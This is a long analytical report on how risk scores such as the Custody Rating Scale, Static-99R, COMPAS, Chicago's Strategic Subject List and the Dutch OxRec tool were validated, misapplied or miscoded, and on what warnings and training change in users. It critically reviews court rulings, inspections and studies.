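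The review left out the Custody Rating Scale, which helps to set every new prisoner's security level. In 2022 Canada's auditor general found, in *Report 4—Systemic Barriers*, that nobody had validated the scale since 2012, or ever validated it for Black prisoners. The Correctional Service of Canada then carried out a series of studies. *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) concluded that the scale remained valid for Indigenous men. It predicted security and behavioural incidents with an AUC of 0.70 for men starting a new sentence, but only 0.58 for men returning to prison after losing their conditional release. Among men rated "maximum", 93% of the first group had an incident, compared with 61% of the second. The same rating can therefore indicate quite different levels of risk in two groups, even when the scale has been validated for the population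 that includes both.

Even the 0.70 may partly be a result of decisions the scale influenced. The scale's rating affects where a man is held, and a maximum-security prison may produce more incidents, or record more of them.

The service and the ombudsman also disagree about who should do the testing. The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) says that a panel of outside academics guided the work on the scale, but the ombudsman wants independent experts to carry out the research. The service was by then developing a guide to help staff consider Indigenous prisoners' social history and strengths when setting security levels. The guide could improve decisions, but it would not show whether the scores are right.

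### A tool that transferred, and one that may not have

Testing can also support using a tool on a new group. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* responded to the Ewert judgment by examining two tools for men convicted of sexual crimes, including Static-99R, a revised version of a tool that Ewert had challenged. Over ten years, Static-99R ranked 375 Indigenous men by risk somewhat less accurately than 848 White men, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72. But its predicted reoffending rates matched the Indigenous men's actual rates well, and the researchers found no evidence of cultural bias. Dropping the tool as a precaution would have meant losing useful information.

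The researchers advised against using a related tool, Static-2002R, on Indigenous men. Its AUC for them was 0.61, compared with 0.72 for White men, and it overestimated their risk. But this advice is based on only 101 Indigenous men. If about a fifth of them reoffended, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC would run from roughly 0.47 to 0.75, so the tool might rank Indigenous men no better than chance or as well as it ranks White men. The researchers say that more data could reverse their conclusion.

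The heart models also varied in how well they worked on new patients. When other teams tested a published model on patients closely related to the original ones, its advantage over chance typically fell by only about 4%, and in more than a quarter of these tests it rose. Whether it is sensible to use an untested score depends on the decision. A hospital might reasonably use one to choose which patients a nurse checks first while it collects data, but keeping someone in maximum security on the same evidence is much harder to justify.

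### Checking a score locally

An organisation that wants to check a score it uses needs to store each score as the user saw it, with the date and software version. It then has to record the outcome for everyone, including people below the threshold, using the developer's definition and time span. It should also record what staff did in each case, since detention or treatment can change the outcome.

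Such a check is less precise when it covers fewer people. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 people a 20% risk, and 20 of them have the outcome. The 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,500 people. *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* describes how the state of Minnesota checked a Canadian-built reoffending tool on 131,899 assessments from 2012 to 2022. A county that releases 20 high-risk people a year would need five years to reach even 100, and by then the people it releases, its policing or the law might have changed.

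Even in a large organisation, a score can look excellent in an overall check while being wrong for a small group, because the average mostly reflects the majority. Pooling data from several places helps, and Public Safety Canada combined five samples to get its 653 Indigenous men. However, a pooled result may hide differences between the places.

If the percentages turn out wrong, the organisation can recalibrate the score by changing the starting value and the slope, as the Tufts researchers did. Recalibration keeps everyone in the same order, so it cannot fix a formula that ranks the wrong people highest. It also cannot supply a missing blood count, or correct records in which behaviour that led to arrests in one neighbourhood went unrecorded in another.

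Recalibrating a score separately for each group can correct the percentages but create a new problem. In the Canadian data, 35% of non-Indigenous men and 42% of Indigenous men in the top band of the Criminal Risk Index returned to custody. A score recalibrated by group would give an Indigenous man a higher risk than a non-Indigenous man with the same criminal history. It would predict returns to custody more accurately, but if the service used it to decide on security levels or parole, it would also widen the disparities that the Supreme Court said the law was meant to reduce.

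## Use for decisions the score was not built for

A score tested on the right people can still be misused for a decision it was not built for. An accurate ranking of offenders by their risk of reoffending can help a probation officer choose whom to supervise closely, but a judge cannot determine a fair sentence from it.

### COMPAS in the sentencing court

The American company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The software uses a person's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from 1 to 10: pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it as its statewide tool in 2012. Judges also saw COMPAS results in the reports they read before sentencing, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether judges could use them in *State of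 Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risks it measured. The COMPAS report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison, but the prosecutor still cited them as a factor in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as being at "high risk to the community" and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on earlier supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

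Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that Northpointe had not designed COMPAS for decisions about imprisonment, and that judges who used it that way ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous someone was. He compared the scores to insurers' risk estimates for groups of drivers. He also said the judge did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that COMPAS had only reinforced his own assessment, and that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without it.

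The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. Loomis had argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the score. A defendant could use these to correct a wrong number of arrests, but not to find out how much the error had affected the score. Loomis also argued that a score built from group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but not if the judge weighed it with other evidence. It also rejected his objection to the use of gender, because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would misjudge both.

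The court then set out what judges could do with COMPAS:

| Allowed, as one factor among others | Not allowed |
|---|---|
| Diverting low-risk offenders from prison | Deciding whether to imprison someone |
| Assessing whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community | Letting the score settle that assessment |
| Setting the conditions of probation and supervision, and responding to violations | Deciding how severe a sentence should be |

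A judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently.

These limits are hard to apply. When the only options are probation and prison, a judge who decides that supervision in the community would be unsafe has in effect chosen prison. Loomis's judge named the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation, yet the court concluded, based largely on his own later account, that he had given it "little or no weight". Nobody can test that account, and even a sincere judge may not notice that a high score has shifted his view.

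The court also required every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment to list these limits and to warn judges that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how the formula weighs each factor.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
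- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

None of these warnings helps a judge work out how much to discount a particular score. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether the warnings change decisions.

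Two judges who agreed with the result wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. She wanted sentencing judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least show whether they understood them.

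The court called COMPAS a "poor fit" for deciding the length of a sentence, because a sentence is also meant to punish and deter.

### Chicago's list of likely victims

In 2013 Chicago's police began testing a Strategic Subject List of people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Under the department's directive, quoted by MeriTalk, the goal was to warn these people about the legal consequences of gun violence and the harm it does to their community.

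*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, evaluated the pilot. The first version of the model estimated a person's chance of becoming a homicide victim. It counted how often police had arrested the person with someone who was later killed, and also counted links to victims through a shared acquaintance. Police staff reviewed the results and put 426 people on the list.

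Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. The evaluators watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their districts, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on it. Only one of the 22 districts formally offered help, by sending a commander and a charity worker to visit people or their families.

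Over the following year, three of the city's 405 homicide victims were people on the list. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than a matched group of similar people who were not on it, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This figure comes from only nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

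The police explanation was that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues accept that this may have helped solve crimes, and many victims of gun violence are also offenders. But the model did not distinguish people likely to be shot from people likely to shoot someone. Detectives who begin with the list are also more likely to find evidence against a guilty person on it than against an equally guilty person who is not.

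One of the evaluators, John Hollywood, blamed the failure more on implementation than on the idea of predictive policing, according to Fortune (2016). The evaluation partly supports his view, because most districts never tried a real prevention programme. Commanders who had a list of names but no services to offer could do little except send officers.

### Medical costs read as medical need

A score can also mislead when it predicts a convenient stand-in for the outcome that matters. Large American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for such a programme. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked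 doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, but the hospital used it to measure how much care the patient needed. Among 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average (1.9 against 1.2), but their care cost only 12% more because unequal access to care reduced spending on their treatment. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

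Correcting this disparity would raise the share of extra-help recipients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also simulated a score that combined predictions of health and cost instead of using cost alone. Healthcare Dive reported that this score reduced the bias by 84%.

Checking predicted costs against actual costs might not have revealed the problem. The hospital used the score as intended, since the developer had built it for choosing patients. A doctor could have spotted the problem only by knowing that "risk" on the screen meant expected spending. Training could explain this to doctors, but having the developer predict the right outcome would be more reliable.

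### A forecast read as advice about treatment

The hospital also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from extra help. But some very sick patients may gain little from another appointment, so even a perfect measure of need would not identify who would benefit most. To find that out, the hospital would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the programme.

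van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, describe how a model for pneumonia ran into this problem. It estimated the risk of death for patients in hospital, and the plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with asthma came out as low-risk. They had done well because hospitals often gave them effective intensive care, which they would have lost if doctors had sent them home.

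Some invented figures show how a correct forecast could lead to the wrong choice:

| | Die if admitted | Would die if sent home | Extra deaths per 100 people sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia with asthma | 5% | 20% | 15 |
| Pneumonia without asthma | 10% | 12% | 2 |

A model built from hospital records can learn only the first column, in which patients with asthma look safer, but a doctor needs the last column to decide whom to send home.

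van Geloven and colleagues call such problems "causal blind spots" and find them in each of the usual ways of handling treatment in a model. Some developers ignore treatment, as in the pneumonia model. QRISK3 has the same weakness, because its developers did not account for patients who started statins during the ten years of follow-up. A patient may therefore appear to be at low risk partly because similar patients later took the drug.

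Other developers include treatment as a predictor. A model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand gives a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If a doctor changes only the answer about medication to "no", her predicted risk drops to 8%. Stopping the medication on this basis would be a serious mistake. People who take it have often had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk but which the model does not record.

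A developer may also build a score using only patients who had the treatment. EuroSCORE's developers, for example, used people who had heart surgery, so doctors cannot use the score to tell what would happen to a patient who decided against an operation. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on heart-lung machines. All 58 used only patients who had received this treatment, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

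A model can predict how changing a treatment would affect a patient's outcome only under three strict conditions. The model must account for every important factor that influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. The way patients entered the data must not create a false link between treatment and outcome. The other predictors must not be effects of the treatment. A randomised trial meets the first condition by design, since chance decides who is treated. With ordinary records, developers need specialised methods and detailed information on when and why patients started or stopped treatment. More data and more powerful machine learning do not remove the problem, because a larger set of hospital records still contains no asthma patients whom doctors sent home.

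### How acting on a score hides its errors

Acting on a score can hide its mistakes. In the toy example, an official who refuses early release to all 150 people under 25 with a prior conviction makes 97 mistakes. None of those 97 people can show that release would have been safe, because they are still in prison. But if the official releases someone who then commits a crime, that mistake goes on record and may be reported in the newspapers.

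It is hard for officials to learn how far to trust a tool when their own decisions affect which outcomes anyone can observe. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who trusts a tool less after seeing it make mistakes, but notes that the model does not directly fit these cases. A bail judge who sees only the failures of people on release may become steadily stricter without ever learning that most detained people would have caused no trouble.

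The next version of the score can have the same gap. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a lender whose new data include only the loans it approved. In the toy example, a developer updating the formula would have outcomes for only three of the four groups. The formula would still give a figure for the fourth, young people with a prior conviction, by combining the effects of age and convictions found in the other three. If a job scheme had meanwhile halved that group's risk, the data would not show it.

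Effective help can make an accurate risk score look wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra support. Suppose 100 students each have a 40% chance of dropping out, and the support halves it. Only 20 drop out, so the score seems twice as high as it should have been. If the developer lowers it to 20%, the school may decide that such students no longer need support, and their risk will return to 40%.

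A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict death in hospital. If doctors respond to a high score by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct, even if treatment would have saved them.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients this way while appearing to become more accurate. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped. With invented survival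 figures for 100 patients of each kind, the result might be:

| | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 40 | 70 | 0.65 |
| After, only slow-growing tumours treated | 20 | 70 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

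The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But if the developer then recalibrated the model to predict 20%, the case for withholding treatment would look even stronger.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a surprising result about calibration. If a model's percentages are correct both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it has not improved anyone's outcome. Either the doctors still treat the same patients, or they have changed treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. So steady calibration, which usually reassures a hospital, can mean that the model is useless for this purpose. The proofs cover a simplified setting where doctors follow a fixed threshold, and a real hospital might miss a small benefit among the ordinary variation in its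 figures.

Conversely, if doctors treat high-risk patients successfully, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could change how people read results such as the low AUC of Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan. This would explain the low AUC only if staff had acted on the predictions and prevented cases, which the AUC alone cannot show.

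### When a new use is defensible

Reusing a score is easiest to defend when the decision depends only on how likely the outcome is, and when a wrong decision does little harm. Van Geloven and colleagues give planning care and offering psychological support as examples. The organisation still has to check that the score ranks people correctly and that its percentages are accurate for the new outcome and group. It also needs a new threshold, because the consequences of a false alarm and a miss will have changed.

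If the new use is to choose a treatment, the organisation needs estimates of what would happen with and without that treatment. Even good estimates don't guarantee better decisions, since staff may ignore or misread them. Van Geloven and colleagues and van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns hospitals or groups of staff to work with or without the model. The researchers compare patients' outcomes, which matter more than the model's accuracy.

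Comparing outcomes before and after a score is introduced is a weaker test, because other things change at the same time. Chicago had about four fewer homicides a month after it began using the list. But when Saunders and colleagues repeated the comparison with earlier start dates, they found drops of about the same size or larger, so the decline had begun before the list existed.

If a trial is impossible, an organisation can still learn something from its own records. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) recommends separating the model's recommendation, the clinician's decision and the treatment the patient received. A patient may go without a recommended drug because the doctor disagreed, the patient refused it or the hospital had none. A record of the treatment alone would not show which of these happened, so it could not show whether the model had influenced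 the doctor.

Courts could test a score by randomly choosing which judges see it, since they cannot imprison people at random. Northampton County did much the same with its child-protection supervisors. If such a trial showed that COMPAS helps judges keep low-risk people out of prison without increasing crime, it would support the first use that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed. It could not justify using COMPAS to set the length of a sentence, which depends partly on how much punishment the person deserves.

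## One case in detail: the Dutch probation service and OxRec

In 2018 the Dutch probation service began using OxRec, the reoffending tool built on Swedish prison records. For the next seven years it applied the tool to people the developers had not designed it for, ran it on faulty software and gave staff conflicting messages about how far to trust it. The justice inspectorate investigated from January to October 2025 and published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* on 12 February 2026.

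Three organisations, including a branch of the Salvation Army, make up the service. Their staff advise prosecutors, judges and prisons on how likely a suspect or offender is to reoffend. They also suggest conditions that might reduce the risk, such as treatment or a ban on visiting a certain place. In 2023 and 2024 they used OxRec about 43,500 times a year. For each report, a worker looks into nine areas of the person's life, such as housing, money and friends, and then answers the 13 questions OxRec uses to estimate the risks of general and violent reoffending.

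The service had good reason to want such a tool, because probation workers often never find out whether a person they advised on has reoffended and so have little chance to learn from their mistakes. OxRec was supposed to show them what had happened to similar people.

### From Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects

Before adopting OxRec, the service asked the developers to test it on the records of 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The tool greatly overestimated how many of them would reoffend, and its AUC was 0.68, compared with about 0.75 in Sweden. The developers recalibrated it by scaling everyone's risk down by the same factor, which corrected the average but left the Swedish weights and the ranking unchanged.

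The Dutch version also used different definitions for 11 of the 13 questions, and the developers acknowledged that this may have contributed to the weaker result. In the Swedish data, for example, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after one's children, so a full-time parent gets the reduction in predicted risk that was estimated from people with paid jobs.

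The Dutch test covered prisoners and people on probation, but the service also used OxRec on suspects who had not been convicted. Some of them may have been innocent, and the Swedish records of convicted prisoners contain little information about what innocent people will go on to do.

The Dutch version also lacked two of the original predictors. The service dropped migration background because scoring people by ethnicity would conflict with the Dutch constitution. Instead, the formula gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. Compared with the original formula, this slightly raises the scores of people without a migration background and lowers the scores of people with one.

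The other missing predictor is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch test data did not record it, so the formula treats everyone as free of it. Workers cannot enter it, even when it is the most important fact in a client's file. The original formula assigns a higher risk to people with severe mental illness, so the Dutch version underestimates their risk.

Setting a missing predictor to a fixed value can be acceptable when a researcher wants the average risk of a whole group, but it causes errors when a worker scores one person. The usual remedy is to refit all the weights without the missing predictor, because each weight depends on which other predictors are in the formula. The service could have had the weights refitted on the Dutch test data, or later on the records it had collected since 2018, but it did neither.

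### Three mistakes in the code

The inspectors also compared the service's software with the published formula and found three mistakes, all dating from 2018.

OxRec uses one formula for prisoners and another for everyone else. The software had swapped them, so prisoners' scores were too low and everyone else's were too high.

The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in detention as a non-prisoner. Because the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were swapped, these people got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. Fixing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

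The weight for drug problems in the software's formula for general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571. In a Cox regression, the correct weight multiplies a person's rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or 1.77, but the software multiplied it by e^0.512, or 1.67. Someone whose two-year risk should have been 40% would get about 38%. The error is small, but it could turn 51% into 49% and so change the label from "high" to "medium".

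### What the 21% measures

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible set of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million in all. For each set they compared the service's version with the developers' full formula, including the two predictors that the service had left out:

| Label in the service's version | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
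| Same as in the full formula | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the service's percentage was too low for 75% of the sets of answers, by an average of 4.9 points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent reoffending averaged about one point, because the two swapped formulas differ less for that outcome.

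In its press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) blames the swap for wrong risk assessments in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The table supports a figure of 21% for general reoffending. That is a share of possible answers, not of recommendations, so it can't be multiplied by 43,500 to conclude that about 9,000 people a year got the wrong label.

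The simulation gives rare sets of answers as much weight as common ones. About half of the sets describe someone with a severe mental illness, presumably a far larger share than among the service's clients. Most sets also seem to describe people detained for at least six months, since three of the form's four answers about time in detention do. The swap lowered those people's scores. The press release's claim that OxRec underestimated the risk in most cases may therefore not be true of the service's actual clients, who include suspects and others whose scores the swap raised.

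The simulation also treats the developers' full formula as correct, although it includes migration background. Part of the 21% therefore reflects differences from a version the service had rejected as unconstitutional. The inspectors gave no separate figure for the coding mistakes and did not compare either version with who actually reoffended.

The mistakes were still serious, because a tool that uses the wrong formula for prisoners should not inform advice about them. But the service would have to recalculate the scores of its real clients to find out how many got the wrong label.

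### What the service taught its staff

The service's training included sound warnings against treating OxRec scores as certainties. Its materials stated that OxRec only supported a worker's judgement and that workers could depart from its results. According to the Salvation Army branch's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, trainers also explain that a score compares a person with the average for similar people. Neither a "low" nor a "high" score shows for certain whether someone will reoffend.

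A training podcast from the service's academy gave a different impression. It advised workers to use both OxRec and their own judgement, but told them that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin.

OxRec's AUC of 0.68 in the Dutch test is better than the 0.5 expected from a coin toss, but far from reliable. Research showing that tools outperform unstructured judgement does not show that judgement is worthless, and these workers followed a structured questionnaire. The podcast's advice also contradicts itself, because if workers' judgement were random, combining it with the score would make the score worse.

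For cases where OxRec rates the risk as low but the worker thinks it is medium, the podcast also suggested checking whether the percentage is only one or two points below "medium" and adjusting one's judgement accordingly. Checking the percentage is useful because 29% and 30% are practically the same risk despite their different labels, but such a small difference gives workers no reason to change their judgement. The inspectors took the passage as encouragement to adopt the tool's result, and saw a risk of automation bias.

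The inspectors also found that the service did not explain well enough how OxRec worked, so staff could not judge for whom it was less reliable. The software did not show how much each answer contributed to the score. A one-sentence warning in the training that scores were too low for people with psychosis would have helped staff more than a general reminder to think for themselves.

More training may not have been enough. Workers who assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences get about six months of training, which covers in depth Static-99R and two related tools, whose manuals run to more than 560 pages. These workers agreed with their tools slightly more often (82.1%) than other workers agreed with OxRec (78%). Agreement alone does not show deference, but there is no sign here that long training reduced it.

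The inspectors interviewed only five workers about how they used OxRec. Workers said they gave it as much weight as their own assessment, that it reduced the need to think and to give reasons, and that it sometimes settled doubtful cases. Some added that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the tool. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on workers' final judgements, and that for violence OxRec had the most influence of all. The university concluded that the tool was not decisive, but it clearly did more than confirm what workers already thought.

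### The warning in 2020

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. The tool uses a score for the person's neighbourhood, and people with a migration background are more common in some neighbourhoods than in others. Removing the question about migration therefore did not necessarily stop migration background from affecting the result.

The service replied that OxRec had no question about ethnicity. In an article written with the lead developer, Seena Fazel, it added that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. Such a small effect makes the neighbourhood score less likely to do much harm, but also harder to justify. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. An organisation that uses them must show, among other things, that they substantially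 improve the predictions.

The service never compared OxRec with a version that left out these two predictors. The inspectors concluded that using them without such a justification was unlawful, though they did not establish that the tool had discriminated against anyone.

### Who could have caught each failure

| Failure | Who could have caught it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped formulas and wrong drug weight | Software team | Calculate a few cases by hand from the published formula |
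| Swedish weights and changed definitions | Developers and managers | Fit the formula again on Dutch records |
| No question about severe mental illness | Developers, managers and individual workers | Fit the formula without it, or warn staff about the low scores |
| Use on suspects | Managers | Test the tool on suspects first |
| Neighbourhood and income | Managers | Compare versions with and without them |
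| Result shown just before the final judgement | Managers and software team | Have workers record their own judgement first |
| Coin-toss comparison | Training academy | Check the script against the Dutch test |

A worker could have noticed that the form had no place for a client's psychosis, but could not have spotted the swap, because the typical error was about five points and a score of 41% looks as plausible as one of 46%. Workers who found a score odd had also heard on the podcast that their own judgement was no better than chance.

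The software team, by contrast, would have found the swap by calculating a single suspect's score by hand. OxRec's formula is public, unlike that of COMPAS, and this helped the inspectors find the mistakes. But publication alone had not led anyone to find them in seven years.

The service had not made any one person or group responsible for its algorithms, and knowledge about them was spread across the three organisations. The developers knew how OxRec had performed in the Dutch test, programmers maintained the code, and workers knew their clients, but nobody was assigned to combine what they knew.

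### The pause and the answers to parliament

The inspectors told the service about the faults in July 2025. They thought it logical to repair OxRec as soon as possible or pause it, but the service warned that a pause would seriously disrupt its work. The service repaired the swap that autumn and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the findings came out. At the usual rate, staff would have used the tool about 25,000 times in those seven months. State Secretary Van Bruggen told parliament that an earlier pause had not seemed responsible because the service first had to agree new ways of working (*Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026).

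*Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) describes the new arrangements. Workers still assess the risk of reoffending with the structured questionnaire and still use the three tools for sexual offences, while safeguards such as review by a colleague replace OxRec. The ministry repeats the service's view that OxRec was a "mirror" for professional judgement and never decided a case. It mentions the repair of the swap but not of the six-month rule, though it promises a full check of the software before OxRec returns.

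The inspectors did not study how much OxRec changed the service's advice, or how prosecutors and courts used that advice. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a memo to the state secretary, notes that the advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial. Jessica Westerik, the director of Reclassering Nederland, could not rule out that the faults had led to some people leaving prison too early or receiving longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

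In Coenradie and Van Bruggen's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), an MP asked whether the government knew of anyone who had demonstrably received an unjustly heavy punishment because of an algorithm, and the government said no. This is weak reassurance, because the government also says nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults changed a worker's advice.

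That is true of a single case, since nobody can rerun a worker's judgement. But if the service still has the answers that workers entered, it could estimate the average effect by recalculating the scores and checking whether people with wrongly raised scores received stricter advice than similar people with correct ones. Researchers did much the same with the faulty child-protection scores in Allegheny County.

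The service plans to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements. It has begun a new test on Dutch data and is examining whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate. Van Bruggen told parliament that the service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions, and agreed that leaving out predictive factors could make the estimates less realistic. The service and the inspectorate also disagreed about whether OxRec counts as an AI system under EU law, a question that Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) take up in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*

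Van Bruggen expected to report to parliament in the autumn of 2026 on the improvements. By early December there was no clear public sign of that report or of OxRec's return.

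## What warnings and training change in users

Dutch probation staff learned in training that an OxRec score only supports their judgement, yet the score still strongly influenced their conclusions. Requirement 6 of Partnership on AI's 2019 report on risk scores in American criminal justice would make training compulsory for people who use the scores.

Clerks and pretrial staff would learn to enter data in a standard way, because a wrongly coded record can produce a wrong score even when the formula is good. Judges, lawyers and court employees would attend regular training on how the tool works, its limits and error rates, what its numbers and labels mean, and how to challenge a classification. They would probably also learn the basics of confidence intervals.

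This list fits the two misuses well. A user who knows the tool's error rate has less excuse for treating "high risk" as a fact, and one who knows its limits can ask whether anyone has tested it on people like the defendant. But the Partnership on AI also called for more research into which forms of training lead to proper use, so courts would have to start training people before anyone knew which forms work.

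### Less trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose a user's predictions of who will reoffend differ from a tool's in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 70 of them and the user in 30. A user who defers to the tool in half of these cases, without knowing which predictions are right, will be right in 50. These are 35 of the 70 cases where the tool was right and 15 of the 30 where the user's own prediction was right.

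A warning might make the user more sceptical, so that they give way to the tool only 30% of the time. They would then be right in 21 of the 70 cases where the tool is right and 21 of the 30 where it is wrong, or 42 in total. The warning would reduce their trust in the tool, as intended, but make their decisions worse.

Training that helped users recognise some of the tool's mistakes would do better. If they still gave way in half of the 70 cases where the tool was right, but in only 30% of the 30 where it was wrong, they would be right in 35 + 21 = 56 cases. Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An experiment that measures only how often people follow advice can't show whether their reliance has become more appropriate.

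### Warnings

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested the kind of warnings that the Wisconsin Supreme Court required after Eric Loomis's appeal. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and used fifty past cases with records of whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Plainer language made essentially no difference, even with an added statement that machine predictions are not very accurate. The warnings also did not change bail decisions when participants saw the prediction from the start instead of first deciding without it.

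A person's estimate can change without changing their decision if it stays on the same side of their threshold. For example, if a juror would detain anyone above 40% and lowers an estimate from 65% to 55% after reading a warning, the juror still detains the defendant.

People may also predict that an event will happen at lower probabilities than a trainer would expect. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked online workers for both the probability that an offender would be rearrested and a yes-or-no prediction. Participants often predicted a rearrest even when they put its probability well below 50%. After seeing the risk assessment tool's estimate, they moved their own estimate towards it but rarely changed their yes-or-no prediction. A course that explains percentages may therefore improve people's estimates without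 changing how they turn an estimate into a yes or no, which is the step where they treat a risk score as a certainty.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača also tried stronger measures. Telling participants the outcomes and paying them for correct answers had a small effect on how often they followed the advice. Adding strong graphical warnings made participants follow the advice less, but the drop came when the advice was closer to the truth. These participants did worse than the sceptical user in the example above, who rejected good and bad advice equally.

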